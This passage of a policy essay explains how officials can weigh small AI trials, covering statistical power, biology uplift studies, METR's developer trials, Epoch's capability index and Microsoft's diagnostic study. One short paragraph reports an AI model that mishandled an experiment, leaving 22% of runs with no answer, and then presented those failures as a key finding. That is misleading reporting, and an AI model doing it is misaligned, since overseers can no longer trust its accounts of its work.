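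In its evaluation strategy for 2026 to 2030, the UK Cabinet Office commits to promoting "test and learn" methods and adaptive evaluation where decisions have to be quick. The OECD likewise recommends policies that can adapt as governments learn. Both approaches require someone with the money for another test and the authority to change the policy. Even if the contract allows it, cancelling a pilot is hard once a minister has announced it as a success.

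### Why one trial can matter to one agency and not another

Policymakers can read a trial correctly and agree about the danger, yet be right to respond differently, because they require different levels of risk before acting. For example, a trial might lower everyone's estimate of a biological danger from 8% to 4%. A safety institute that asks companies to keep a filter they already run should keep asking, because the filter costs little compared with the possible loss and the institute's threshold is therefore perhaps 1%. A regulator with a threshold of 5% for making companies build an expensive screening system had good reason to go ahead before the trial, but no longer does. A science ministry that would license all biology software only if the risk exceeded 20% had no reason to act before the trial, and still has none.

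Agencies may also be counting different things. A business department will notice what a rule costs companies, while a health agency will notice the deaths it might prevent. If each puts only its own concerns into *C* and *L*, they will get different thresholds for the same measure, and another trial won't resolve their disagreement. Somebody, usually ministers or a central department, has to count the costs and losses for the whole country.

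A trial that cannot change an agency's current decision may still be useful. It might show which group of users to protect, or bring the estimate close enough to the threshold for the next trial to settle the decision. But an agency paying for a trial should first write down which results would change its plans.

### The Department for Education's eight principles

England's schools face a milder version of the same problem. The Department for Education's *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology* (2026), published on 24 September, sets out eight principles for policy on technology that changes faster than traditional research can provide definitive evidence. A working group of the department's Science Advisory Council developed them, with AI in schools as a main example. The council, which the department set up in 2024 to give it independent advice, has up to 12 members,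 mostly from universities.

Athene Donald, the physicist who chairs the council, says in *AI and Inequalities in Schools* (2026) that the framework's eight principles show policymakers how to combine different sources of evidence, assess the limitations of each, and update their understanding as new findings emerge. The framework's term for this process is "Bayesian Evidence Accumulation". The framework should help officials and school leaders judge whether a new product is safe and effective and protects children's rights.

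An official considering an AI mathematics tutor could combine sources by reading the Sierra Leone trial alongside English schools' test results and teachers' accounts of how pupils use the software. The official would assess limitations by noting that an English comprehensive may get less help from the developers than the schools in that trial did. They would then form a provisional view and revise it when the next study appeared, instead of waiting for a conclusive one.

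Under the basic updating rule, the posterior after each study becomes the prior for the next, but the official should hold that prior less firmly if the company has rebuilt its tutor between studies.

Donald also wants officials to ask whether software helps children's long-term learning or only helps them answer the question in front of them. A trial that ends with a test in the same week can't distinguish the two. She places equity above all the principles, by which she means whether a tool works differently for pupils with special educational needs, boys and girls, different ethnic groups, or richer and poorer families. Small trials are poorly suited to that question. If a fifth of the pupils have special educational needs, the standard error for those pupils alone is more than twice that for the whole trial, so a tool could work badly for them without the trial showing it.

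The government is meanwhile collecting evidence on a large scale. Leaton Gray (2026) reports in *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession* that its £24 million EdTech Testbed will involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges, and that ministers envisage AI tutoring for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. She doubts that tests of individual products can answer the most important question, which is how children's development changes when they no longer have to do certain tasks themselves. Casper and colleagues make the same complaint about AI research in general, that people study what is easy to measure and policymakers then treat the rest as though it mattered less.

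Leaton Gray is right that a trial's organisers have to choose what to measure, but that is a reason to follow some pupils for longer as well as to run product trials. In the meantime, the department can require different amounts of evidence for different uses of the same software. A school can cancel a subscription at the end of term, but it can't easily make up for a year in which a pupil learns little. The department could therefore let schools offer an AI tutor as extra practice on fairly weak evidence, and ask for much stronger evidence before the tutor replaces lessons with a teacher.

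## How much a small sample can show

Most of the trials officials get will be small, whether they act early or wait. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, only three had more than 1,000 participants, and some had fewer than 20. The first disagreement is therefore about how much weight to give an estimate from a small trial. Some people would update a lot on a careful estimate, while others think an estimate from so few people is mostly noise. One team that ran a very small trial argues that researchers in this field shouldn't seek statistical power at all.

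### What a null result excludes

At the success rates Active Site's designers had assumed, about 75 people per arm would have given their trial 90% power. But only 6.6% of the Internet-only arm succeeded, about a third of the rate they had expected.

The smallest effect that a trial has a good chance of detecting, usually an 80% chance, follows from its standard error. Active Site used a one-sided test at the 5% level. Such a test looks only for a benefit, and it has at most a 5% chance of finding one if there is none. An estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For 80% of estimates to get that far, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, which makes about 2.49 in all. If a share *p*₁ of people succeed without AI and *p*₂ with it, and each arm has *n* people, the smallest detectable effect is the gap that satisfies

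$$p_2-p_1 = 2.49\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With *p*₁ at 6.6%, *p*₂ at 20% and 77 people per arm, the standard error is 5.4 points. Multiplying by 2.49 gives 13.4 points, which is the gap between 6.6% and 20%. LLMs would therefore have had to triple the success rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Fisher's exact test, which the team used in the end, is stricter with such small counts and requires a success rate of about 21% for the same power. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports slightly higher power than the formula above gives, 73% rather than 67% at a success rate of about 17%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would have needed about 250 people in each arm.

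The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so a "not significant" result alone is weak evidence against a doubling. The counts are more informative. There were nine successes, four with LLMs and five without. Given that total, this split is about 2.4 times as likely if LLMs make no difference as if they double the odds, and about six times as likely as if they triple them. Someone who had thought "no difference" and "double" equally likely should now put "no difference" at about 70%.

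The smallest effect a trial can detect is easy to confuse with the largest effect its data still allow. The smallest detectable effect depends on the trial's design and was about 13 points here, so the trial could easily have missed a gain of 10 points. The largest effect still allowed depends on the result. Because the LLM arm finished slightly behind, that limit was about 7 points, so the result is evidence against a 10-point gain.

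*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests equivalence testing for researchers who expect little or no effect. They decide beforehand the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data exclude effects that large. Such a test on Active Site's data would have excluded a benefit of 10 points but not one of 3. "We can exclude a gain of 10 points" is much more useful to an official than "we found no significant difference".

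### Exaggerated and wrong-sign results

When a small trial does find an effect, it can exaggerate the effect or get its direction wrong. Suppose an AI tool really adds 5 points to a team's success rate, and a trial of it has a standard error of 10 points. In an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, only estimates beyond about 20 points in either direction count as significant, so any significant estimate is at least about four times the size of the true effect. The chance of a significant positive estimate is about 7.2%, and the chance of a significant negative one is about 0.7%, so about one significant result in eleven would make this helpful tool look harmful.

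Gelman and Carlin (2014) call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors, and recommend that researchers estimate the risk of both. The table shows these estimates for a trial with a standard error of 10 points.

| True effect | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant estimate | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% | 24 points | 9% |
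| 10 points | 17% | 25 points | 1% |
| 20 points | 52% | 28 points | almost none |
| 30 points | 85% | 33 points | almost none |

The average statistically significant estimate barely changes as the true effect grows from 5 points to 20, so an official who sees only the significant results of trials like this one can hardly tell a weak tool from a good one.

METR's early-2025 trial had a standard error of about 9 points, so the table's figures apply to it fairly well. The confidence interval around its estimate of a 19% slowdown only just excluded zero. If the true slowdown was 10%, the trial was unlikely to find a significant result, and a significant result would probably have at least doubled the true figure. That doesn't prove that 19% is too high. The estimate would be suspect if METR had published it only because it was significant, and there is no sign of that. But people may well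 have noticed and repeated it because it was significant and surprising, which would similarly bias the results that officials hear about.

Critics of these calculations rightly point out that nobody can say how much an estimate exaggerates an effect without knowing the effect's true size. *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022), a critical reply, accepts that an estimate exaggerates if there is already good evidence for a smaller figure, but denies that this is reasoning about power. Gelman and Carlin themselves say the largest challenge is finding a plausible effect size from outside evidence. Critics also reasonably question whether anyone should use the method. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he wouldn't typically use these tools himself, because he would rather not summarise data by statistical significance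 at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the original paper recommends the calculations both before and after collecting data.

Officials can avoid most of this exaggeration by using the basic updating rule, which doesn't involve statistical significance. Suppose an official expects a tool to add nothing, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and then sees an estimate of 24 points with a standard error of 10. Under the rule, the official should move a fifth of the way toward the estimate, to just under 5 points. The correction is only as good as the prior, and an official who had no idea what to expect would accept nearly all of the exaggeration.

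A stricter standard of significance is a less reliable remedy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a *p*-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. (The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect.) This would prevent many false alarms, but with a standard error of 10 points, an estimate would have to reach 28 points to qualify, so the few that did would be even more exaggerated. The stricter standard works properly only with larger samples, roughly 170 to 300 people in each group for the modest effects that the guidelines recommend planning for. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 people in total. In a trial that tests for a dangerous capability, missing a real effect may also be worse than a false alarm.

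### Many tasks by few people

Researchers often try to get more out of a small sample by giving each person many tasks. This helps less than it might appear to, because results from the same person tend to be similar. If a department gives an AI tool to ten staff but not to ten others, and everyone completes 50 tasks, it will have 1,000 results. But if the AI group happens to include three unusually quick people, their 150 results will make the tool look better than it is.

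The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. When *J* people each do *k* tasks, and each person stays in one condition throughout, the results are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

$$\frac{Jk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If 20 people each do 50 tasks, and results from the same person have a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.2, the 1,000 results give about as much information as 93 independent ones. Adding more tasks could not raise that above 100. Doubling the number of people would double the information, while doubling the number of tasks would add about 4%.

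METR reduced this problem by assigning tasks instead of developers, so a quick developer sped up both sides of the comparison. But AI may also help some developers more than others, and 246 tasks by 16 people is too small a sample to show much about that. If the effect had a standard deviation of 20 points across developers, the estimate for developers in general would have a standard error of at least 5 points (20 divided by the square root of 16), however many tasks each one did.

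The LLM arm led on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps in Active Site's trial, but those steps weren't independent. The same people took every step, and within a task anyone who failed at the start couldn't complete the later steps. Treating the steps as independent overstates the evidence, because it implies that if LLMs made no difference, the LLM arm would do this well only about once in 180,000 trials. The team's statistical model instead treated each person's furthest step in a task as one result. For the individual tasks, it gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that LLMs had helped people progress.

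Participants can also affect each other's results. One may contaminate shared laboratory equipment and ruin several others' samples, and colleagues in an office pilot swap tips. If a department gives a tool to whole teams, the number of teams limits what it can learn, so it may learn little more from six teams of 20 than from a few dozen unconnected people.

Running the same 100 benchmark questions ten times shows how consistently a model answers them, but gives little evidence of how it would do on other questions. When it announced its guide *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency NIST warned that common analyses can mix up different notions of performance and misstate the uncertainty.

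### Partial pooling

Several related tasks can still add information if researchers analyse them together. Active Site could have estimated the effect of LLMs separately for each of its five tasks, but each estimate would have been very uncertain. It could instead have assumed the same effect for all five, which is hard to believe. Partial pooling is a compromise in which a statistical model estimates how much the effect varies between tasks and pulls each task's estimate towards the average. The pull is stronger when the effect varies little between tasks, and it is strongest for the noisiest estimates.

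The basic updating rule also applies to a single task, with the results from the other tasks as the prior. Suppose one task shows a gain of 20 points with a standard error of 10, while the average across all the tasks is 5 points and true effects differ between tasks with a standard deviation of 5. The estimate for that task falls to 8 points, because it keeps only a fifth of the 15-point gap between the task's result and the average.

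For Active Site's three core tasks, pooling narrowed the interval for the ratio of the two arms' success rates from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35, and gave a 78% probability that LLMs had helped. The estimated effect changed from a small harm to a small benefit because the pooled analysis also used data from people who finished only some of the tasks, and LLM users had done better on most individual tasks.

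Pooling assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about another. Much of the evidence of a benefit came from cell culture. Whether it should raise anyone's estimate for assembling DNA depends on the biology and the AI models, and there is reason for doubt because the models often recommended the wrong DNA fragments. Five tasks are also too few to show how much the effect varies, so the pooled result depends partly on what the analysts assume about that variation. The three other statistical models the team tried broadly agreed on the average effect but differed on the individual tasks, so officials should trust the average more than the estimates for each task.

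The team chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results, which is another reason to give it less weight than the preregistered comparison. If a tool is useless, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. Active Site had a respectable reason for pooling and disclosed the timing, but nobody can know whether the team would have looked as hard for a more sensitive method if the main comparison had shown a clear benefit. Organisers of similar trials can avoid this doubt by preregistering a pooled analysis.

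### Description instead of power

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person trial at Los Alamos, argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They think researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, including how they use the model and what mistakes they make at each stage, and give these observations as much weight as the success rates.

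A small trial can reveal problems that a success rate would not show. When researchers tried out a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video, it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers also found the voice and video features distracting and mostly went back to text. o1 did not seem to invent buttons, but some people complained that its long answers slowed them down. These observations also suggest a possible safeguard, which is for models to refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biology equipment.

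The same study's results were as fragile as its organisers warned. With five people in each group, a difference must be at least four successes, or 80 percentage points, to be statistically significant. On the first attempt, three people with o1 completed the procedure, compared with one without it. After two attempts, the totals were four with o1 and three without. Mass spectrometry did not detect the intended protein in samples from two of those seven people, one from each group, which leaves three confirmed successes with o1 and two without. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, so these rates don't show how well people would do without that help.

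It is harder to accept Romero-Severson and colleagues' claim that uplift studies don't currently feed into "go/no-go" decisions that need a single unambiguous answer. Paskov and colleagues report that governments and companies increasingly use these studies to decide whether and how to release models, and some decisions do depend on a number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of good practice in which a company agrees in advance that a gain of 30 percentage points among novices would count towards a higher risk rating.

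A regulator with that threshold would learn almost nothing from the Los Alamos success rates. Four successes against three is a gain of 20 points, but the interval runs from about 30 points worse to 60 points better. Suppose the regulator had expected a gain of 15 points, with a standard deviation of 15, which implies a 16% chance that the true gain was above 30. Under the updating rule, the result lowers that chance to about 15%. With similar success rates, a trial would need about 150 people in each group to narrow the interval to 10 points either side. After seeing Active Site's much larger trial, the same regulator would be nearly certain that the gain on its three core tasks was below 30 points.

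The description would instead help the regulator choose a safeguard once a model has crossed a threshold, because it covers which instructions novices relied on and where they went wrong.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because even a few successes in the AI group would stand out. But a small trial can't establish that a task is that hard. If none of five people without AI succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, compared with about 4% if none of 76 succeeds.

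Their rule of thumb for sample size has a similar weakness. They suggest dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt, so a 1% chance of giving up would call for 100 people with AI. They want to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time, but a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

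The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that small studies may not be enough and that, all else equal, a larger one is better. They would like one or more large, rigorous trials, perhaps run by a consortium, to find exactly where AI helps people. Researchers could then turn those points into benchmarks to run on every new model. A small descriptive study costs far less than such a trial and is a sensible way to prepare for one.

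### What STREAM asks small studies to disclose

Readers can judge a small study only if its report contains the necessary details. STREAM is a reporting standard for the documents that AI companies publish about new models. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria concern benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and a report can earn full, half or no credit for each. Several of them matter most when samples are small:

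- The report should give the number of test questions, the number of times the company ran the test, and a confidence interval or similar measure for each score.
- If people took the test for comparison, the report should say how many there were, how the company recruited them, what qualifications they had, and how much time and help they got.
- It should state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether the company chose those scores before running the test.
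- It should say what results would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether the company registered this beforehand with a credible outsider.

A company can withhold dangerous details from the public if it gives them to an independent body that vouches for them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with the standard and argues that more detailed reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

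McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting this first version of STREAM is not enough for an uplift study. Their appendix gives provisional advice based on interviews with people who have run such studies. Organisers should be clear about what their study does and doesn't have the power to show, especially if a tight budget kept the sample small. They should also describe how they recruited participants, how they trained them to use AI, and what they did to stop the comparison group from using it.

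STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could run a poor test on a handful of people, describe it fully and get the highest score. The full description would let critics explain why the test was poor, which is a real improvement on reporting only that a model gave novices "limited" help.

### Reading the report of a small trial

An official without statistical training can check four things in a few minutes.

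- The confidence interval. If the decision would be the same at both ends of it, the trial is precise enough for that decision, however small it was. If the report gives only a *p*-value or the words "no significant difference", the official should ask for the interval.
- The smallest detectable effect. Few reports state it, but for an ordinary two-sided test with 80% power it is about 0.7 times the full width of the 95% interval. METR's early-2025 interval was 37 points wide, so that trial could reliably detect only effects of about 26 points or more.
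- Preregistration, including the dates. Active Site registered its main outcome before participants started work, but its detailed analysis plan only after the trial had begun, while the analysts were still blinded. A report that gives one registration date for everything may be hiding differences like these.
- The number of independent people. This means the people, or the teams if whole teams shared a condition, and not the tasks, prompts or hours. The official should also look for the number in each group and the number who dropped out. If the headline finding is about a subgroup, such as older staff, only the people in that subgroup count. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the sample needed to show that an effect differs between groups at about four times that needed to show the effect itself.

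## Whether a result on one task carries over to others

Even a trial with thousands of participants measures only the tasks its organisers chose, and officials usually want to know about different ones. Some researchers think AI's abilities are so uneven that each result applies only to the task tested. Others reply that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so a good measurement of one ability is evidence about many.

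The basic updating rule turns this into a disagreement about a single number. Suppose an official is equally unsure about AI's effect on two tasks, with variance *v* for each. Let *r* be the correlation between the two effects in the official's mind, so that *r* is 1 if learning one effect would settle the other and 0 if it would reveal nothing. If a trial of the first task gives a result of *x*, where the official expected *m*, the official's estimate for the second task should move by

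$$r\,\frac{v}{v+s^2}\,(x-m)$$

The official who expected no gain, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and then saw a gain of 20 with a standard error of 10 should raise the estimate for the tested task by 10 points. The estimate for the untested task rises by 8 points if *r* is 0.8, but only 2 if *r* is 0.2. Even if a trial with no chance error found the same gain, the estimate for the untested task would rise by only 4 points with an *r* of 0.2. Officials almost never have a measured value of *r*, so people argue about what benchmark scores imply about it.

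### How an index combines benchmarks

The case for a high correlation rests largely on indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Few models have been tested on all 41 benchmarks, but many have been tested on several. If models tested on two benchmarks did much worse on the second, the second is harder, and the index adjusts upward for a model tested only on that one.

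Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model at the same time as a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73%, and one 20 points more capable should score 88%. A steeper slope means scores rise from low to high over a narrower range of capability. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

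Once the curves are fitted, a model's index score gives an expected score on every benchmark in the index, including those it hasn't been tested on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out this method and also uses it to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations.

A model's overall score can hide differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering, so it ranks below Astra overall but above it in software engineering. These differences are small, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released about 14 months apart, differ by 20 points on the overall index. At that pace, and if the subject scores share the overall scale, Astra's software engineering is about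 four months behind its mathematics.

That is decent evidence that abilities are correlated, but some of the correlation is less informative than it looks, because newer AI models are better at nearly everything. Almost any two abilities will therefore correlate across several years of releases, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase as children grow. The correlation could be much weaker among models on sale in the same month.

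The benchmarks also resemble each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train AI for the test, as schools do for the SAT. Forty-one tests with the same weakness can agree and still poorly predict performance on work that is hard to grade. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* similarly objects that the index measures a model's tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same.

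Comparing AI models with people is harder still. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test-takers to the same kind of model. Some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty suits both, and the analysis tries four separate skills instead. Employers can usually assume that someone who passes a difficult accountancy exam can also read a chart, but they can't assume this about an AI model. Officials can easily make that assumption because they have learned from judging people which abilities go together.

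### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested whether models that score high on its index can do useful work in its own office. In Hong's November 2026 test, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees.

The October round of the test gives a better idea of what went wrong. It covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. A manager would have rejected every piece of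 work or sent it back for revision.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered graph, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one.

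The test leaves out work that AI can already do, which makes failure more likely. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, models will keep failing the ones that remain, however much of the office's work is automated. An official who wants to know what share of a researcher's job AI can do has to count the dropped tasks too.

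Other tests of realistic work had similar results. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI's work on freelance projects, such as architecture and video, with a paid professional's. Fable 5's work was at least as good on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 also led on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

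The models that led on realistic work were generally strong on benchmarks too, so the index was a fair guide to which models would do best, but a poor guide to whether the best would be good enough. To predict that, Epoch AI would need to know the new task's difficulty and slope, which it can estimate only by trying several models on the task. An index is therefore more useful to an official choosing between two suppliers than to one deciding how many staff a department will need.

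### The choice of cases in Microsoft's diagnostic study

Medicine offers a clearer example of how much a comparison depends on the cases in it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests until it is ready to name a disease. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system was right on 80% and the physicians on 47%.

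The 36% is for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. Without them, physicians got 22% right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). An earlier version of the study, a 2025 preprint, reported a wider gap. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised that version for denying its 21 physicians textbooks and help from colleagues, which doctors rely on every day.

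| Cases and conditions | AI | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, no references (2025 preprint) | 85.5% | 20% | 65.5 points |
| Hard cases, no references (2026) | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| Hard cases, with references (2026) | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| Typical emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The AI's lead over physicians halves from the top row to the bottom row, almost entirely because the physicians become more accurate. The AI's accuracy falls by only 5.5 points. A headline that AI is "more than twice as accurate as doctors" would be true of the hard cases but not the emergency ones.

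A health ministry thinking about family doctors' surgeries would need results that aren't in the table. Most patients at these surgeries have common complaints, which doctors presumably diagnose correctly much more often than the cases in this study. If doctors are right 90% of the time, no AI can beat them by more than 10 percentage points, and one that stays at 80% would do worse. The study is also a limited guide to policy on hard cases, because a generalist who was stuck on one would normally refer the patient to a specialist. Microsoft compared its system only with individual physicians, so the study doesn't show how it would compare with a specialist team.

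There is some evidence that diagnostic skill carries over from puzzles to real patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The experiments included real emergency cases, and in one the model correctly suspected that lupus was causing a patient's heart inflammation. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model only had to read what staff had recorded. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will interact directly with MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently.

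### Differences within METR's late-2025 trial

Results can also differ between tasks of the same general kind. In the reanalysis of METR's late-2025 data, AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. In a separate calculation that let the effect vary between developers, the largest estimated saving for any developer was 25%.

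This is weak evidence of unevenness. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no confidence intervals. METR's own interval for the new recruits was 24 points wide, so chance could easily produce a 7-point difference between two groups of tasks. The highest of several dozen estimates is also likely to be high partly by luck, although the calculation reduces this problem by pulling each developer's estimate towards the average.

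METR's earlier trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them on average, but they may still know which tasks it helps with most. If they do, and the difference between tasks is real, a department could use its programmers' forecasts to decide where to try AI first, without trusting their estimates of the hours saved.

### Why results fail to carry over

A test may not measure what its name suggests. Researchers call this problem construct validity, and Paskov and colleagues treat it as something to settle before asking whether AI caused a difference. A benchmark called "legal reasoning" might mostly test whether a model remembers statutes. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to assess the other four. Mislabelled benchmarks usually overstate AI's real-world effects, because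 test designers favour questions with clear answers and AI developers can train models for them. A narrow measure can also understate the effects. For example, timing how long software developers take over each task misses any work they would never have attempted without AI.

Weak elicitation makes a trial understate what a model can do. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and practice needed to get a model's best performance, and it can matter as much as the choice of model. MAI-DxO is a form of elicitation because it puts an existing model through a structured diagnostic procedure. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint of Microsoft's study, reports that this raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. A hospital that tried the same models without the procedure would have underestimated them by about that much on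 those cases. But the hospital couldn't simply add 11 points for other cases. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the benefit depended heavily on the model inside the system and was limited in emergencies.

The freelance projects show how much effort good elicitation can take. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work so the first could revise it. The best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months, but the Center for AI Safety improved the tools and brought in newer models at the same time, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

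When the policy question is about ordinary staff, a trial with very good elicitation overestimates what they will get from the model, because they won't set up a second agent to criticise the first. A trial for a safety institute should give the model all the help that a determined attacker could arrange, while a trial for a department buying office software should give it only the help that the department will pay for.

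A trial can overstate or understate AI's benefit to people whose experience differs from the participants'. The novices in Active Site's trial received wrong advice about DNA fragments. A trained molecular biologist would probably have noticed the error, so the results may understate what AI can do for experts. But where AI mainly supplies knowledge that experts already have, a trial on novices will overstate the benefit to experts. METR's first trial may understate the benefit to newcomers, because the developers who took part already knew their code well.

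Trial organisers rarely get the users they want. In most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, they recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Seven of the 16 studies aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse, but nobody can recruit actual attackers for such a study.

Trials of single steps usually overstate the effect on a whole job. If a job has 20 steps and AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all 20 right only about 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Time savings also shrink when measured over the whole job. If drafting takes a fifth of an official's week and AI halves it, the week's work gets only 10% shorter, or less if someone has to check the drafts. Active Site's LLM users were ahead on nearly every intermediate step but finished the full sequence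 no more often than participants without LLMs.

Results for individual steps can understate the overall effect when one step had been preventing the rest of the work. A small charity that couldn't afford a translator may gain far more from machine translation than the hours it saves, because the charity can now run a service it didn't have before.

AI that fails when it works alone may still be a valuable assistant. In the Epoch test, a draft that met 65% of the criteria counted as a failure, but a researcher who could fix that draft in two hours instead of spending six writing one would save four hours. A test of autonomous work therefore tends to understate the benefit to people who can spot and fix the errors, but it tends to overstate the benefit to people who can't, or who ignore good advice. Microsoft's study doesn't show how much AI helps physicians, because it compared AI with physicians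 and did not compare physicians who had AI with physicians who didn't.

The direct way to measure this difference is to test the same model alone and with human users on the same tasks. Such trials are scarce, and Paskov and colleagues observe that current evaluations largely compare AI systems with each other. METR's early-2025 trial comes closest. Access to AI slowed its developers down, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often do the core of their tasks alone. In a looser comparison from biology, o3 scored high on virology questions, but Active Site's novices made only small gains with AI. In both cases the model looked better alone than its users' results would suggest, but two cases are too few to support a general correction.

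### Questions about a trial's task

An official can judge how close a trial is to a policy question by describing the policy's task in the same detail as the trial's, then comparing the two. Suppose a health ministry is considering a system like Microsoft's for family doctors. It could ask:

- Who chose the cases, and why those? Journal cases are unusually hard. The ministry should ask for results on a random sample of ordinary appointments, or at least for separate results on easy and difficult cases.
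- What could the comparison group use? Family doctors have references, colleagues and specialists to call on, and references alone raised physicians' accuracy on the hard cases by 14 points.
- Will the AI work alone or advise someone? If doctors will make the final diagnosis, the ministry needs a trial of doctors with the system against doctors without it.
- How skilled were the users, and how much help did the model get? A result that depended on Microsoft's engineers or on a specially trained doctor may not survive in a surgery with neither.
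- Where did the measurement stop? A correct diagnosis is one step in a patient's care. The simulation did not establish whether anyone would receive better treatment or recover sooner.
- What mistakes did the AI make? Missing a rare disease and sending a healthy patient for a risky test both count as one wrong answer, but a ministry would weigh them very differently.
- Did several models take the same test, and did they finish in the order that their general scores would predict? If so, the ministry can make some use of an index when it chooses between suppliers. If a weaker model came first, the task probably depends on something that the index doesn't capture, and the ministry should test each system itself.

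## Whether an old result can be corrected for newer models

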